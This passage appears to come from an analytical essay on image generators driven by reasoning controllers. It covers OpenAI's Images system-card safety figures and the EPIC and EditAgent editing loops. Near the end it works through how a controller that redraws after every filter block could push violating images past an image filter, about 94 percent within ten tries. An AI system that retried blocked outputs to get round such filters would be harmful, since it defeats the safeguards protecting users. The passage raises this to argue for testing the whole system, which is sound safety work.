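OpenAI attributes the drop from 22.0 to 6.7 percent to safe-completion training, which teaches the reasoning model to turn a harmful request into a safe one instead of carrying it out. The card doesn't explain the filters' lower catch rate. A likely reason is that in thinking mode the reasoning model makes safe the blatant requests that a filter would easily recognise, so the remaining violations tend to come from prompts that look harmless. The prompt filter's catch rate fell much further than the image filter's, which fits this explanation. Thinking mode might also turn some requests into images whose faults are harder to see. Comparing each prompt's output in both modes would help separate these explanations.

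The final rates are nearly equal because the two changes cancel out. Out of every 1,000 images, standard mode produced 220 violations, of which the filters caught 211 and missed about 9. Thinking mode produced 67, of which the filters caught 58 and missed about 8. Thinking mode therefore produced about 153 fewer violations, but almost the entire reduction was in violations that the filters caught. The remaining difference between the modes is too small to distinguish from chance.

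Later announcements emphasise a loop in which a person does the checking. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), from September, describes comments that users can place on a picture and edits that hold up better over several rounds. A user who points at the floating deck and writes "add piers here" supplies the same kind of verdict as EPIC's tools. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), from November, promises 50 percent faster generation, short animations and more control over editing rounds, and reports usage of 4 billion images a week.

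### Where the goal, the memory and the next step are

In EditAgent, one vision-language model plans the steps, locates objects and judges the results. The system tracks which requirements have been met from step to step, but the general editor receives only a picture and an instruction at each call. EPIC stores its goal as a list of requirements and its memory as a record of earlier attempts, and fixed rules choose the next action. Its language model does little after reading the prompt. In both systems, the parts that direct the search are outside the image network, though in EPIC they are not all in the language model.

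Mun and colleagues in effect ran the swap test when they replaced the generator and editor with models from another family, Qwen-Image. On 240 prompts, the score rose from 31.3 for a single picture to 69.4. The controller worked toward the same requirements, and the system made 13.4 calls to the generator or editor per prompt, almost the same as before. This supports the whole-system view's claim that planning takes place outside the generator, but not the idea that planning is spread evenly over the parts. The controller sets the system's goals, while the image models limit how well the system can meet them, as the gains from EditAgent's specialised tools show.

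Unlike best-of-n, these loops correct their work. If someone repainted a cup between two rounds of EPIC, the next check could detect the change and the rules could have the editor restore the colour. In Demski's terms this is control, and EditAgent adds selection among candidates at each step. EPIC doesn't meet the narrower definition of planning, because it doesn't predict an edit's effect before trying it. EditAgent's planner comes closer, since it arranges steps that depend on one another, although it doesn't have to compare several arrangements.

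Before calling the generator, a reasoning model could work out that a bridge's foundations come before its piers and the piers before the deck, and put that order into the prompt. The system would then contain a written plan for building the bridge, and the picture would illustrate it. The searches over noise have no part that could hold such a plan.

### Testing the parts and the assembled system

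Testing the parts of a system separately can be misleading, as the figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0 show. In standard mode, the filters missed 3.9 percent of violations. Thinking mode produces violations 6.7 percent of the time. Engineers who multiplied these rates would predict that 0.26 percent of thinking-mode images would be undetected violations. The measured figure was 0.84 percent, more than three times as high, because the controller had changed what reached the filters. Comparing only the two modes' catch rates would instead overstate the risk by making thinking mode seem less safe than standard mode.

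Testing the assembled system avoids both errors but can't show which part provides the safety. The final safe rates were nearly equal, at 99.1 percent in standard mode and 99.2 percent in thinking mode, but if both filters failed, undetected violations in this test would rise to 22.0 and 6.7 percent, respectively.

The protection an image filter provides also depends on what the system does after a block. In thinking mode, 242 violating images came from prompts that passed the prompt filter, and the image filter caught 184 of them, or 76 percent. OpenAI's card describes blocking such images. Suppose a controller instead redrew the image after every block, and the request always produced a violation. If the filter's errors were independent, the chance that a violating image got through within ten attempts would be 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94 percent. The real figure would differ because the filter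 probably makes similar errors on similar images, but testing the filter on single images would not reveal the risk from repeated attempts.

Tests of the generator alone still show what it can do without a controller. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), researchers adapted language-model tests of biological and cyber capabilities. They had the image models draw pictures containing both written reasoning and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither model reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability in either area. These results put some limit on what the image models can work out by themselves, but not on what a system can do when its reasoning model finds the answer first and passes it on as text to draw.

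Tests of a controller alone, like Mun and colleagues' audits, check whether it extracts every requirement from a prompt and judges finished pictures correctly, but not whether the editor can carry out its instructions. OpenAI's safety tests for Images 2.5 measured outcomes for the whole system. The safeguards missed unsafe images from the two new models on 1.09 and 1.41 percent of the adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64 percent for Images 2.0, but neither difference was statistically significant. The April test gave Images 2.0 a rate of about 0.9 percent, so results from the two cards are not directly comparable, even for the same product.
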